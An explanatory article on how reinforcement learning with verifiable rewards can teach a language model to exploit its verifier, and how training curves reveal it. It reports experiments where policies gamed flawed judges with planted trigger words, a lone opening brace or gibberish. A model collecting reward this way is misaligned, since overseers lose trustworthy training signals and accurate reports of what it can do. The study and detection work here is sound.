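# How training curves show a language model exploiting its verifier in reasoning reinforcement learning

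## The training loop and the quantities it logs

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on questions with known answers. The model being trained, called the policy, writes a solution. A verifier compares the final answer with the reference, and the training algorithm makes accepted solutions more likely. The simplest verifier is a small program, but often it is a second language model. Most open reasoning models were trained with some version of RLVR.

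When the policy happens to produce a kind of response that the verifier wrongly accepts, the algorithm reinforces it as it would a correct derivation. Some policies trained against language-model verifiers have learned in this way to collect reward without solving the problems. A run produces hundreds or thousands of responses at every step, more than anyone reads, so people watch a few curves instead.

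### One step of training

The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. Take one question from the batch. The policy samples a group of $G$ responses to it, each with its own reasoning and its own final answer. The verifier gives response $i$ a reward $r_i$, say 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected. The algorithm then converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how the response did relative to its group:

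$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the verifier accepts 2 of 8 responses. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58, whether or not its answer is correct. Every token in a response is assigned that response's advantage. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable in their context and tokens with a negative advantage less probable, within a limit on how far one update can change the policy. The next step starts from the updated policy.

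If the verifier gives every response in a group the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation of an open-source training library, lists the share of such groups among the logged metrics and describes it as "all answers are correct or incorrect". That description is accurate only if the verifier is right, because the metric measures the share of groups in which the verifier accepted every response or rejected every response.

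A "step" has no standard size. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) sampled 8 responses to each of 1,024 questions per step, while *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sampled 8 responses to each of 32 questions. A hundred steps is therefore about 819,000 responses in the first setup and 25,600 in the second. Some curves count gradient updates instead of sampling rounds. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) made 16 gradient updates per round and plotted its main accuracy curve against gradient updates, so each round spans 16 units of the horizontal axis.

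### Why language models replaced rules

*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes a rule-based checker as extracting a piece of text from the response, normalising it and comparing it with the reference under some notion of equivalence. That notion can be too narrow. Huang and colleagues show a checker rejecting two correct answers: 45° where the reference is $\pi/4$, on a question that asks for an angle, and $n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)/24$ where the reference is the binomial coefficient $C_n^4$.

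To see how common this is, they took responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o label each one as matching the reference or not (GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93). They then ran three popular checkers on the same responses. Precision, the share of accepted responses that really are correct, was between 0.98 and 1.00 throughout. Recall, the share of correct responses that the checker accepts, was another matter:

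| Rule-based checker | Math | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified (general science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

The Verl checker mostly matches strings, which probably explains why it comes last in every column. The other two can parse mathematical notation, but they still miss about one correct answer in eight on Skywork-OR1 and around half on general science. Recall also fell as the model writing the responses got stronger.

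One solution is to change the questions. *DAPO* used a language model to rewrite each problem so that its answer is an integer. For example, if the original answer is $11 - 2\sqrt{6}$, the new problem asks for the sum of the three integers in that expression, which is 19. This works for competition mathematics but little else. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that the choice between rule-based and model-based verifiers matters little when answers are mostly numbers, but a great deal when they are complex mathematical objects.

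The alternative is to have a language model judge whether an answer is equivalent to the reference. In the simplest version, the model receives the reference answer and the answer extracted from the response, sometimes with the question, and returns 1 or 0. Huang and colleagues also instructed it in the prompt to return 0 for a random string. They built a hybrid as well, in which the language model judges only the answers that the rule-based checker rejects. This recovers many of the correct answers that the checker wrongly rejected, with fewer calls to the model, but the model still has to judge every nonsensical response. For tasks without a single right answer, such as creative writing or medical advice, the verifier scores the response against a rubric, a written list of criteria, which a rule-based checker cannot do.

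### Error rates and the reward gap

A verifier's false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong responses that it accepts. Its false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct responses that it rejects, which is 1 minus recall. Rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct responses. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that language models used as verifiers tend to err by accepting wrong responses, with exceptions.

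A verifier can have high precision and still have a high false-positive rate. If 90 of 100 responses are correct, and a verifier accepts all of those and 1 of the 10 wrong ones, its precision is 99% and its false-positive rate is 10%. Precision measured on a strong model's output, where wrong answers are scarce, can therefore hide a high false-positive rate. Error rates can also change during training. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors, whose rates remain constant through training, from systematic errors, which depend on some feature of the response. The policy can learn to produce or avoid that feature, which changes the error rate.

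The reward gap puts the two directions into one number. At training step $t$, with $N_t$ responses,

$$G(t) = \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i=1}^{N_t}\left(r_i^{\text{verifier}} - r_i^{\text{check}}\right)$$

where the second score comes from a check that gives no training reward: a stronger model, a rule-based checker or a human. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write it in this form for a deliberately biased judge set against the same judge without the bias. With 0/1 rewards and a perfect check, the gap follows from the error rates. If $a$ is the share of responses that are truly correct, then

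$$G = \mathrm{FPR}\,(1-a) - \mathrm{FNR}\,a$$

A verifier can be inaccurate even when the gap is zero, because its false positives and false negatives can cancel. The Hugging Face checker has a recall of 0.88 on Skywork-OR1, so if a policy gets half its answers right, the gap is about −0.06 in a healthy run. A check that misses correct answers raises the gap instead. If the verifier is flawless but the check is a rule-based checker with a recall of 0.47, as on general science, the gap is above 0.25 when half the responses are correct, even without any exploitation. The change in the gap over training is usually more informative than its level.

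Logged rewards also differ in scale and in what they include. *DAPO* gives −1 for a wrong answer where others give 0, and adds a penalty for very long responses. In Hugging Face's library, the curve named "reward" is a weighted sum of all the reward functions in use, and each function also has its own curve. The subtraction should use only the verifier's own curve, on the same scale as the check.

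### Four scores under similar names

Published curves have labels such as training reward, proxy reward, oracle reward, clean reward and validation accuracy. These quantities differ in what scores the model's answers and which questions it answers.

| Score | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier reward, training questions | Whether the policy is getting better at winning acceptance | Why it is |
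| Verifier reward, held-out questions | Whether that success carries over to new questions, beyond memorised answers | Whether the acceptances are deserved |
| Checked accuracy, training questions | The reward gap, when both scores cover the same responses | Whether the policy learned a general skill or these particular questions |
| Checked accuracy, held-out questions | Whether the policy has become better at the task | The cause, when it stalls or falls |

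Verifier reward on held-out questions is the logged quantity most likely to mislead. A held-out set is the standard safeguard in most of machine learning, but it doesn't expose exploits that generalise. An opening phrase that makes the verifier accept a wrong answer will also work on questions the policy has never seen.

Comparing verifier reward with checked accuracy on the same training responses isolates verifier error. Huang and colleagues came close to this by sampling 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint and having GPT-4o judge the policy's responses. Many runs report only verifier reward on training questions and checked accuracy on a benchmark, so a gap between the two can come from verifier error, ordinary overfitting, or both. *DAPO*, which used a rule-based verifier on integer answers, reports that final training reward often had little relation to validation accuracy and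 attributes this to overfitting. Sampling settings can also differ between training and evaluation. Huang and colleagues capped responses at 8,192 tokens in training and 16,000 in evaluation, so the levels of their two curves were not strictly comparable.

If training makes only one pass through the data, training questions differ little from held-out ones, because the policy answers each one before being trained on it. Egashira and colleagues used a single pass for this reason. Gupta and Joshi recommend that studies report an independently judged reward beside the training reward, and name the evaluation grader separately from the verifier.

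### Length, entropy and distance from the starting model

The training program computes the remaining curves from the responses and their token probabilities, without a judge. Response length is the mean number of tokens per response. This mean can be misleading when the program cuts off many responses at the length limit, so Hugging Face's library also logs the minimum and maximum lengths, the share of responses cut off, and the mean length of the rest.

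Entropy measures how spread out the policy's next-token probabilities are. At position $t$, where $s_t$ is the question plus the response so far, it is

$$H_t = -\sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s_t)\,\log \pi(a \mid s_t)$$

with the sum running over every token $a$ in the vocabulary. It is 0 when the policy is certain of the next token and about 0.69 when it hesitates equally between two. The logged curve is an average of $H_t$, and there are two ways of taking it. Xu and colleagues average within each response first and then across responses; *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) averages over all tokens at once. Take a 10-token response with entropy 2.0 per token and a 990-token response with entropy 0.2. The first method gives 1.1, the second about 0.22. When a policy begins to mix very short responses with long ones, the two curves can part company for no deeper reason than this.

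KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a question $x$ and responses $y$ that the policy itself generates,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

A token to which the policy gives probability 0.9 and the starting model 0.1 adds $\log 9$, about 2.2, to the log-ratio inside the brackets. Training programs can't sum over all possible responses, so they estimate the quantity from the sampled ones. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares the two common estimators. For a single token, with $\rho = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$, the first is $-\log \rho$ and the second is $\rho - 1 - \log \rho$. The second is never negative and varies less from sample to sample. *DeepSeekMath* uses the second.

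The KL divergence curve is often missing. The original GRPO subtracted a KL penalty to keep the policy near the starting model, but *DAPO* dropped the penalty on the grounds that a model learning long reasoning has to move far from that starting point anyway, and many others did the same. Hugging Face's library sets the penalty to zero by default and logs the divergence only when the penalty is not zero. Even when the curve is logged, it may not measure distance from the original model. The iterative variant in *DeepSeekMath* replaces the reference model with the current policy at each round, which returns the measured distance to zero.

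### Plateau, divergence, collapse

When a model starts to exploit a verifier's false positives, verifier reward can keep rising while checked accuracy either stalls (a plateau) or falls (a divergence). Gupta and Joshi draw roughly this distinction.

"Collapse" is a looser term. Egashira and colleagues apply it to any run whose checked accuracy eventually declines, which includes divergence. "Entropy collapse" means a rapid fall of entropy towards zero, which also happens in runs with a sound verifier. In the narrow sense of collapse, which is the most useful for reading curves, the policy stops answering questions and produces an empty response, a stock phrase or a single symbol regardless of what was asked. Checked accuracy is then close to zero, while verifier reward may be near its maximum.

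## Why a rare false positive can take over a policy, and why it looks sudden

A policy that later collapses may have written its stock phrase only once in a thousand responses before training. A small advantage repeated over many GRPO steps is enough to make the policy write little else.

### One exploit in a group of eight

Suppose the policy samples eight responses to a question. Two are correct, one is wrong but contains a trigger, and five are wrong without a trigger. The verifier accepts three, so the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48. The wrong response with the trigger gets the same advantage as the two correct ones, about +1.29, while each rejected response gets about −0.77.

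With $m$ accepted responses in a group of $G$, each accepted response has an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-m)/m}$, which is larger when fewer responses are accepted. In a group of eight, a single accepted exploit gets about +2.65 if no other response is correct, but only +0.38 if six others are. An exploit is therefore reinforced most on hard questions. Averaged over many groups of eight, a rare exploit that works 90% of the time has an advantage of about 0.74 on a question where half of the honest attempts succeed, and about 2.38 where none do.

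Several experiments are consistent with this arithmetic. Wu and Tang's *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) capped the number of correct responses that could contribute to each update, at values from 50 down to 10. The lower the cap, the sooner the two models they trained went back to exploiting. In *SimHack* (2026), Deng, Bie and Ponomareva found that exploitation in coding tasks began earlier when easy problems came first than under many other orderings. They suggest that this ordering groups the hard problems late in training, when correct solutions offer little competition to exploits.

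*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a set of experiments by the AI company Prime Intellect, rewarded a small model for following writing instructions and, without telling it, for using the word "silver". The word reached half of the responses after 38 steps when the instructions were almost impossible to satisfy, and after 77 when the model could still improve at them. But it also spread fairly fast (47 and 51 steps) when the instructions were so easy that the model had a perfect score from the start. Prime Intellect added the keyword reward to the task score, so in that case only the keyword could make one response score higher than another. A verifier that returns only 0 or 1 would not produce this result, because an exploit adds no reward on a question that every honest attempt solves.

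Once all eight responses are exploits that the verifier accepts, the standard deviation of their rewards is zero and the policy stops learning from that question. The same happens if seven are exploits and the eighth is a correct solution, because the verifier accepts that one too. If the eighth is a real attempt to solve the question but fails, its advantage is −2.65. A policy that nearly always exploits the verifier therefore gets no credit for solving a question and a heavy penalty for trying and failing, which entrenches the exploit. A KL penalty, if the run has one, would still pull the policy back.

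### A simple model of the growth

A simplified model with only two behaviours makes it easier to see how long the takeover lasts and what the curves look like during it. The model does not describe any particular run. On each response, the policy exploits the verifier with probability $p$ and otherwise makes an honest attempt. Exploits are never correct, but the verifier accepts them with probability $f$. Honest attempts are correct with probability $a$, and the verifier judges them without error.

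If a behaviour grows in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average, then

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = k\,p\,(1-p)\,(f-a)$$

where $k$ sets the speed of learning. The average reward is $pf + (1-p)a$, and an exploit beats it by $(1-p)(f-a)$, which is where the last two factors come from. The factor $p$ is there because the policy has to produce an exploit before the algorithm can reinforce it.

If $p$ starts at 0.001, with $f = 0.9$ and $a = 0.5$, the log-odds of exploiting, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, rise at a constant rate. But people plot rewards and accuracies, which depend on $p$ itself and do not change at a constant rate. The first column below gives time as a share of the wait until half of all responses are exploits.

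| Time, model above | Time, squared model (below) | Exploit share $p$ | Verifier reward | Checked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 33% | 89% | 1% | 0.504 | 0.495 |
| 68% | 99% | 10% | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 132% | 101% | 90% | 0.86 | 0.05 |

The training curves show almost nothing for the first two thirds of the wait. With 256 responses per step, chance moves the mean reward by about 0.03 from one step to the next, so the rise to 0.504 is invisible and even the rise to 0.54 could pass for noise. In the last third, verifier reward climbs by 0.16 while checked accuracy falls by 0.20. Real runs show similar jumps, sometimes sharper.

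A plain policy gradient makes the wait longer and the jump steeper. Suppose the policy has one adjustable parameter, the log-odds of exploiting. Gradient ascent on the expected reward changes that parameter at a rate proportional to $p(1-p)(f-a)$, and a change in the log-odds changes $p$ by a further factor of $p(1-p)$. So

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = k\,p^2\,(1-p)^2\,(f-a)$$

At the same $k$, it now takes almost 150 times as long for half of the responses to become exploits. The exploit share stays below 1% for the first 89% of that time. GRPO's division by the standard deviation has little effect in this example because the standard deviation stays between 0.46 and 0.50 over that period.

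Schaul, Borsa and colleagues studied the same dynamics in small reinforcement-learning problems in *Ray Interference* (2019). They attribute the extra factor of $p$ to the policy generating its own training data, which means it learns little from a behaviour it rarely tries. Supervised training on the right answers lacks that factor, and in their example it has no such plateaus.

The optimiser affects which equation is closer to real training. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that natural gradient ascent, which measures the size of an update by how much it changes the probabilities, follows the first kind of growth law, while plain gradient ascent on the logits only resembles it. A language model also has billions of shared parameters, so neither equation should hold exactly.

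Prime Intellect ran an experiment that allows a rough test. It asked Llama 3.2 1B for a story about an ancient forest and rewarded one arbitrary word per run. The last two columns are calculated from the two equations, each scaled to give the observed 11 steps for "forgotten".

| Rewarded word | Share of responses at the start | Steps to 50%, observed | First equation | Squared equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
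| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 47 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 24 | 147 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 | 26 | 220 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 | 29 | 421 |

The first equation fits well for starting shares down to about 1.5%, but is too fast below that. The squared equation is far too slow throughout. The results for the rarest words deserve some caution, though. The starting shares are all consistent with word counts from 640 responses, and if they were measured that way, the figure for "Tuesday" rests on a single occurrence. The words also differ in how easily they fit into a story about a forest.

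Even so, "Tuesday" appeared in 47.7% of responses by step 100, so starting in only one or two in a thousand did not prevent it from taking over. In the separate "silver" experiment, the word's share rose from near zero to about half in roughly 20 steps. The variance of its reward within groups peaked at about the same time, then fell back to zero as nearly every response came to contain the word.

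On more realistic tasks, the starting share alone is a poor predictor of how soon an exploit takes over. Deng and colleagues collected 325 coding runs and found cases where a policy that exploited more often before training took longer to be taken over. Runs with identical settings also differed. Part of this variation is luck in sampling. An exploit with a share of 0.1% appears about eight times in a step of 8,192 responses, but only about once every four steps when a step has 256. Sampling more responses per question also made exploitation start earlier in their runs, presumably because the policy found the exploit sooner.

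Exploits also spread from one problem to another, which a model with a single $p$ cannot represent. Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to some of their runs and estimated how much reinforcing an exploit on one problem raises the exploit rate on others. On the problems with the strongest estimated influence, the policy had written shortcuts, such as hard-coding the outputs of a few test cases.

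### Triggers planted in an arithmetic task

The growth model holds honest accuracy fixed, but in a real run the policy is also learning to solve the task. Egashira and colleagues show how much this matters. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check perfectly, and planted errors in the verifier. In one run it accepted any response containing "python", and in another any response containing "Certainly".

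With a clean verifier, Qwen answered 85.6% of new questions correctly on a single attempt (pass@1). With the "Certainly" trigger, it stopped improving at 64.3%. With the "python" trigger, it fell from about 20% before training to 0.6%. The same split between plateau and collapse appeared in OLMo, in runs with different random seeds, and in a 32-billion-parameter model.

The policy trained on "Certainly" put the word at the start and then mostly did the sum correctly. The policy trained on "python" stopped doing arithmetic and instead wrote something like Python code followed by an invented output. The verifier accepted both kinds of response every time, so the rewards within each run no longer differed and learning stopped.

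This is clearer when each policy gets 16 attempts per question. After training on "Certainly", Qwen solved 90.0% of questions at least once, about as many as after clean training (91.0%), so the plateau left the ability in place but didn't make it reliable. The collapse after training on "python" removed the ability, and Qwen solved only 4.0% of questions, down from 86.2% before training.

To predict which outcome a trigger leads to, Egashira and colleagues define its conditional advantage. They score a sample of responses with the perfect checker, compute each response's advantage from those scores, and average over the responses that contain the trigger. A positive value means that responses with the trigger are correct more often than the rest. They then trained about 60 policies, each with a different three-word or three-token phrase as the trigger. Four of them illustrate the range:

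| Trigger | Share of responses at the start | Conditional advantage | Final checked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases associated with correct work led to plateaus. "Reason step by", which comes from the prompt, led the policy to repeat the prompt over and over. "Let me verify" had a similarly negative conditional advantage but was less than half as common, and died out.

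Gupta and Joshi conclude that harm follows the product of conditional advantage and initial frequency. This is a useful rough guide, since a common trigger tied to bad answers is the worst case. But the product does not rank even these four runs correctly. "Add the first" has a small positive product but did more harm than "let me verify", whose product is slightly negative. It is safer to treat the two factors separately. The sign of the conditional advantage distinguishes runs that plateau from runs that collapse, and frequency matters most when that sign is negative.

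The growth model with fixed accuracy also wrongly predicts that "Let me verify" would take over, because the verifier accepted every response containing the phrase, while honest attempts succeeded only about 20% of the time at first. The phrase did not take over, most likely because the policy learned arithmetic fast enough to close the gap between $f$ and $a$ before the exploit had spread.

The same competition between the exploit and honest attempts explains the results when the "python" trigger worked only some of the time. At 50%, the policy did not exploit it, and training was nearly as good as with a clean verifier. At 80%, training was much slower but did not end in full collapse, and Qwen began to collapse before recovering from around step 100. In the growth model, an exploit that works half the time is rewarded more often than honest attempts while their accuracy is 20%, but less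 often once their accuracy passes 50%. This crossover comes later if the exploit works 80% of the time and never happens if it always works.

A trigger has no effect if the policy never produces it. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, and its curve resembled the clean one. This fits both growth equations, in which a trigger that starts at zero stays at zero.

### Breaking the lock

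Egashira and colleagues also tried switching to the perfect checker at regular intervals. When they used it once every 10 steps, the runs that had plateaued were only delayed. The "python" run still collapsed at that rate, though a little more slowly, and needed the perfect checker every second step to avoid collapse.

In most cases the policy kept using the trigger, and the false-positive rate still rose to 1. The policy learned to write the trigger and solve the problem in the same response. The flawed verifier then accepted every response, so it no longer influenced learning, and all the remaining signal came from the steps with the perfect checker.

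An exploit may return after training has removed it from the policy's output. In an experiment with exploitable tests, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) took a model that was exploiting in about 40% of responses and trained it on a trusted reward for 80 steps, which cut the rate to 3%. When the original reward was restored, exploitation reached 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. Starting at 3% would shorten the wait in either growth equation.

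### Random errors, and the limits of a single error rate

Random errors give the policy no trigger to learn, so what matters is how often they occur in each direction. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the consequences for GRPO with a mean-field analysis, which follows the average change in the policy and ignores sampling noise. Their key quantity is Youden's index,

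$$J = 1 - \mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FNR}$$

or equivalently the acceptance rate for correct answers minus that for wrong ones. If $w$ is the probability of a wrong answer to a given question, and there is one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong one, then

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the reward. This is the squared growth law again, with $J$ in place of the reward difference. When $J$ is positive, wrong answers die out, more slowly the smaller $J$ is. At zero there is no systematic learning. When $J$ is negative, wrong answers take over.

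They tested this on Python coding problems by randomly flipping the verdicts of unit tests. Their model solved about 13% of validation problems before training. After 1,410 gradient updates, it solved 20.8% with clean verdicts ($J=1$), 18.6% at $J=0.7$, 13.4% at $J=0$ and 0.16% at $J=-0.1$. At $J=0.3$, it solved 16.0% when all the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when they were all false positives. As predicted, accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative. The runs were too short to test the stronger prediction that every run with a positive $J$ eventually reaches the same accuracy.

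For triggerable errors, $J$ can be badly misleading. In the two-behaviour example, the verifier accepts only 0.18% of wrong answers at the start, so $J$ is 0.998 and the verifier looks almost perfect. $J$ has fallen to 0.4 when half of the responses are exploits, but it stays positive throughout a complete collapse, approaching 0.1 as checked accuracy goes to zero.

The theory of Rad and colleagues allows error rates to change over time, although their experiments hold them fixed. It gives every wrong answer the same false-positive rate, but some wrong answers may pass the verifier far more often than others. It also lets the policy move probability directly onto correct solutions, whereas in the growth model the policy can only move probability onto honest attempts, which may fail. If getting the right answer were as easy to learn as a stock phrase, correct solutions would eventually dominate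 in the growth model too, because the verifier accepts all of them and only 90% of exploits.

Egashira and colleagues show that a verifier's initial error rate can be a poor guide to how training turns out. When the verifier accepted half of all wrong answers at random, Qwen's score was about three points lower, at 82.2%. In another pair of runs, the verifier accepted answers close to the correct one. Accepting them on only one side, say only those slightly too high, halved the false positives but made the outcome worse, probably because the policy learned to err in that direction.

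But not every natural false positive grows into an exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained policies on coding problems whose tests passed some wrong programs. With $J$ well above zero, the share of false positives did not grow. However, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs. These were mostly on particular tasks, a pattern that was not visible in the average.

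A theory of triggerable errors has to keep track of which wrong answers the verifier accepts. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, do this for a fixed verifier that accepts every correct response. Let $P$ be the share of responses it accepts and $q$ the share of those that are wrong. Under gradient ascent on verifier reward,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{q}{1-q} = P(1-P)\left[(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2\right]$$

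Here $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ are the directions in parameter space that make correct, wrongly accepted and rejected responses more likely, respectively. The second term in the brackets is never negative and increases with $q$, so it makes exploits grow faster as they become more common. The first term can have either sign, and it slows the growth of exploits when learning to turn rejected responses into correct ones also moves the policy away from exploits, which makes the term negative.

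Let $P$ be the fraction of responses the verifier accepts and $q$ the fraction of accepted responses that are wrong. As verifier reward rises, checked accuracy falls whenever $P\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\frac{dP}{dt}$, meaning the policy loses more correct responses to exploits than it gains from rising acceptance. In a small simulated problem, accuracy improved steadily when 10% of accepted responses were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and fell throughout when 50% were wrong.

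This analysis leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the theory of exploitable errors for group-relative training that Gupta and Joshi call for is still at least partly missing. Moya and colleagues did test the prediction with GRPO. The model had to replace the digits in a sequence, but the verifier checked only the last two. Every prompt contained a hint that was right in those two places and wrong elsewhere. Exploits were common from the start because the model's earlier training had included equal numbers of exploits and correct answers. After 20 rounds, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% of the responses were correct.

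## Verifier reward rises while checked accuracy stalls or falls

In ordinary training, unlike in experiments with planted triggers, nobody knows beforehand which wrong answers the verifier will accept. Huang and colleagues documented several runs in which the policy found such answers. They trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model using GRPO without a KL penalty. Most of the runs used DeepScaleR, a collection of competition mathematics problems. Their hybrid verifier combined Hugging Face's rule-based checker with a language model that re-judged the answers the checker rejected. For comparison, GPT-4o judged answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint, which gave what they call the oracle reward.

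### A fine-tuned verifier in mathematics

The researchers had tried to improve the verifier that failed. They started with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, and had it judge a 32-billion-parameter model's answers to 1,000 DeepScaleR questions. They then fine-tuned the small model on the roughly 20,000 judgements that agreed with GPT-4o's. On answers that the rule-based checker rejects, its average precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62.

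Verifier reward and oracle reward stayed close for about 450 steps, then verifier reward rose sharply and the two diverged. Towards the end of the run, oracle reward fell steeply and benchmark accuracy collapsed.

Most of the exploits replaced the answer with either a single symbol or a long string of random characters. In one published example, the problem was to compute 1/10 + 2/20 + 3/30, the reference answer was 0.3, and the policy output only an opening brace. The verifier treated the brace as a set containing 0.3, equated a one-element set with its element, and accepted the answer. In another, the reference answer was 2039191 and the policy output a few lines of gibberish. The verifier restated the task and then marked the two as equivalent without comparing them.

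The fine-tuning data probably contained nothing like this, because it came from a strong model's real attempts at the questions. The prompt may have mattered too. The published prompt for the untrained verifiers includes an instruction to reject random strings, but the prompt for the fine-tuned one does not.

Huang and colleagues then repeated the experiment on Skywork-OR1, a harder set of mathematics problems, and on WebInstruct-Verified, which covers subjects such as physics and finance.

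| Training data | Verifier reward leaves the oracle | Benchmark | Before training | Rules only | Rules plus fine-tuned verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | about step 450 | Mean of six mathematics benchmarks | 41.0 | 55.0 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 | about step 400 | Mean of six mathematics benchmarks | 41.0 | 58.7 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | about step 200 | GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 36.4 | 41.4 | 35.9 |

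On WebInstruct-Verified, the reward gap reached about 0.2. If GPT-4o judged correctly, the verifier accepted wrong answers in at least a fifth of all responses. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond stopped improving and then declined. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so the score of 35.9 is one correct answer fewer than before training and 11 fewer than with rules alone. With one sampled answer per question, each score has a standard error of more than three points, so the reward curves are better evidence of an exploit than the benchmark.

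The mathematics scores come from the best checkpoint of each run. In a run that ends in collapse, that checkpoint most likely dates from before the exploit took over, so the score leaves out everything that happened afterwards. This is probably why the DeepScaleR result, 55.6 against 55.0, looks like a small success. Best-checkpoint scores can still reflect the useful training a run loses when it collapses. On Skywork-OR1, the run with only the rule-based checker could keep improving after step 400, which may be why it finished 3.2 points ahead. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting the final checkpoint along with the best one, which would have been enough to reveal the problem on DeepScaleR.

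### The same policy with other verifiers

A reward curve that diverges from the oracle means little unless other curves from the same policy and data stay close to the oracle. Huang and colleagues report several that do. The most detailed comes from a DeepScaleR run in which the rule-based checker was backed by xVerify-3B-Ia, a discriminative verifier, which returns a verdict without first writing out its reasoning.

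| Step | Verifier reward | Oracle reward | Gap | Accuracy on AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.4326 | 0.4315 | 0.0011 | 6.9 |
| 250 | 0.5083 | 0.5047 | 0.0036 | 15.2 |
| 300 | 0.5233 | 0.5203 | 0.0030 | 18.6 |
| 350 | 0.5338 | 0.5303 | 0.0035 | 17.2 |
| 400 | 0.5551 | 0.5516 | 0.0035 | 16.2 |
| 450 | 0.5244 | 0.5232 | 0.0012 | 19.3 |
| 550 | 0.5555 | 0.5527 | 0.0029 | 21.7 |

The gap never exceeds 0.004 and shows no trend. Gaps this small suggest that both judges scored the same responses, since two separate samples of 1,000 would typically differ by about 0.02 by chance. Both rewards dip by about 0.03 between steps 400 and 450 and then recover, so a change of that size in verifier reward is not by itself a sign of an exploit. Had this run stopped improving at step 400, as an exploited run might, its best score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, would have been 18.6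 instead of 21.7.

The untrained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B is the closest control, because the fine-tuned verifier is the same model with extra training. With the untrained model as verifier, the verifier reward also stayed near the oracle reward. One sentence in the paper calls the untrained verifier by the fine-tuned one's name, which puts the exploited verifier among the stable ones, but the curves and the rest of the text make clear that the untrained verifier was the stable one.

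But the untrained verifier is not robust. Huang and colleagues later tested both models on 471 questions with deliberately nonsensical or manipulative answers. The untrained one accepted 23.6% of the empty-symbol answers and 20.8% of the gibberish. The fine-tuned one accepted more empty-symbol answers (29.5%) but less gibberish (10.6%). xVerify-3B-Ia accepted 0.2% of the empty-symbol answers and none of the gibberish.

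The policy exploited only one of the two small models. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy was too weak to find the errors of the other, an untrained verifier. The difference in prompts could also explain the result, as could chance, since there is only one curve for each verifier. The acceptance rates alone don't explain the exploit either. In the xVerify run, the policy was getting about half of its training questions right, so a symbol that the verifier accepts 29.5% of the time would earn less reward than an honest attempt on an average question. The policy must have found symbols that the verifier accepted more often than average, or used them on questions where honest attempts nearly always failed. A test that averages over a fixed list of attacks will therefore tend to underestimate the exploits that training can find.

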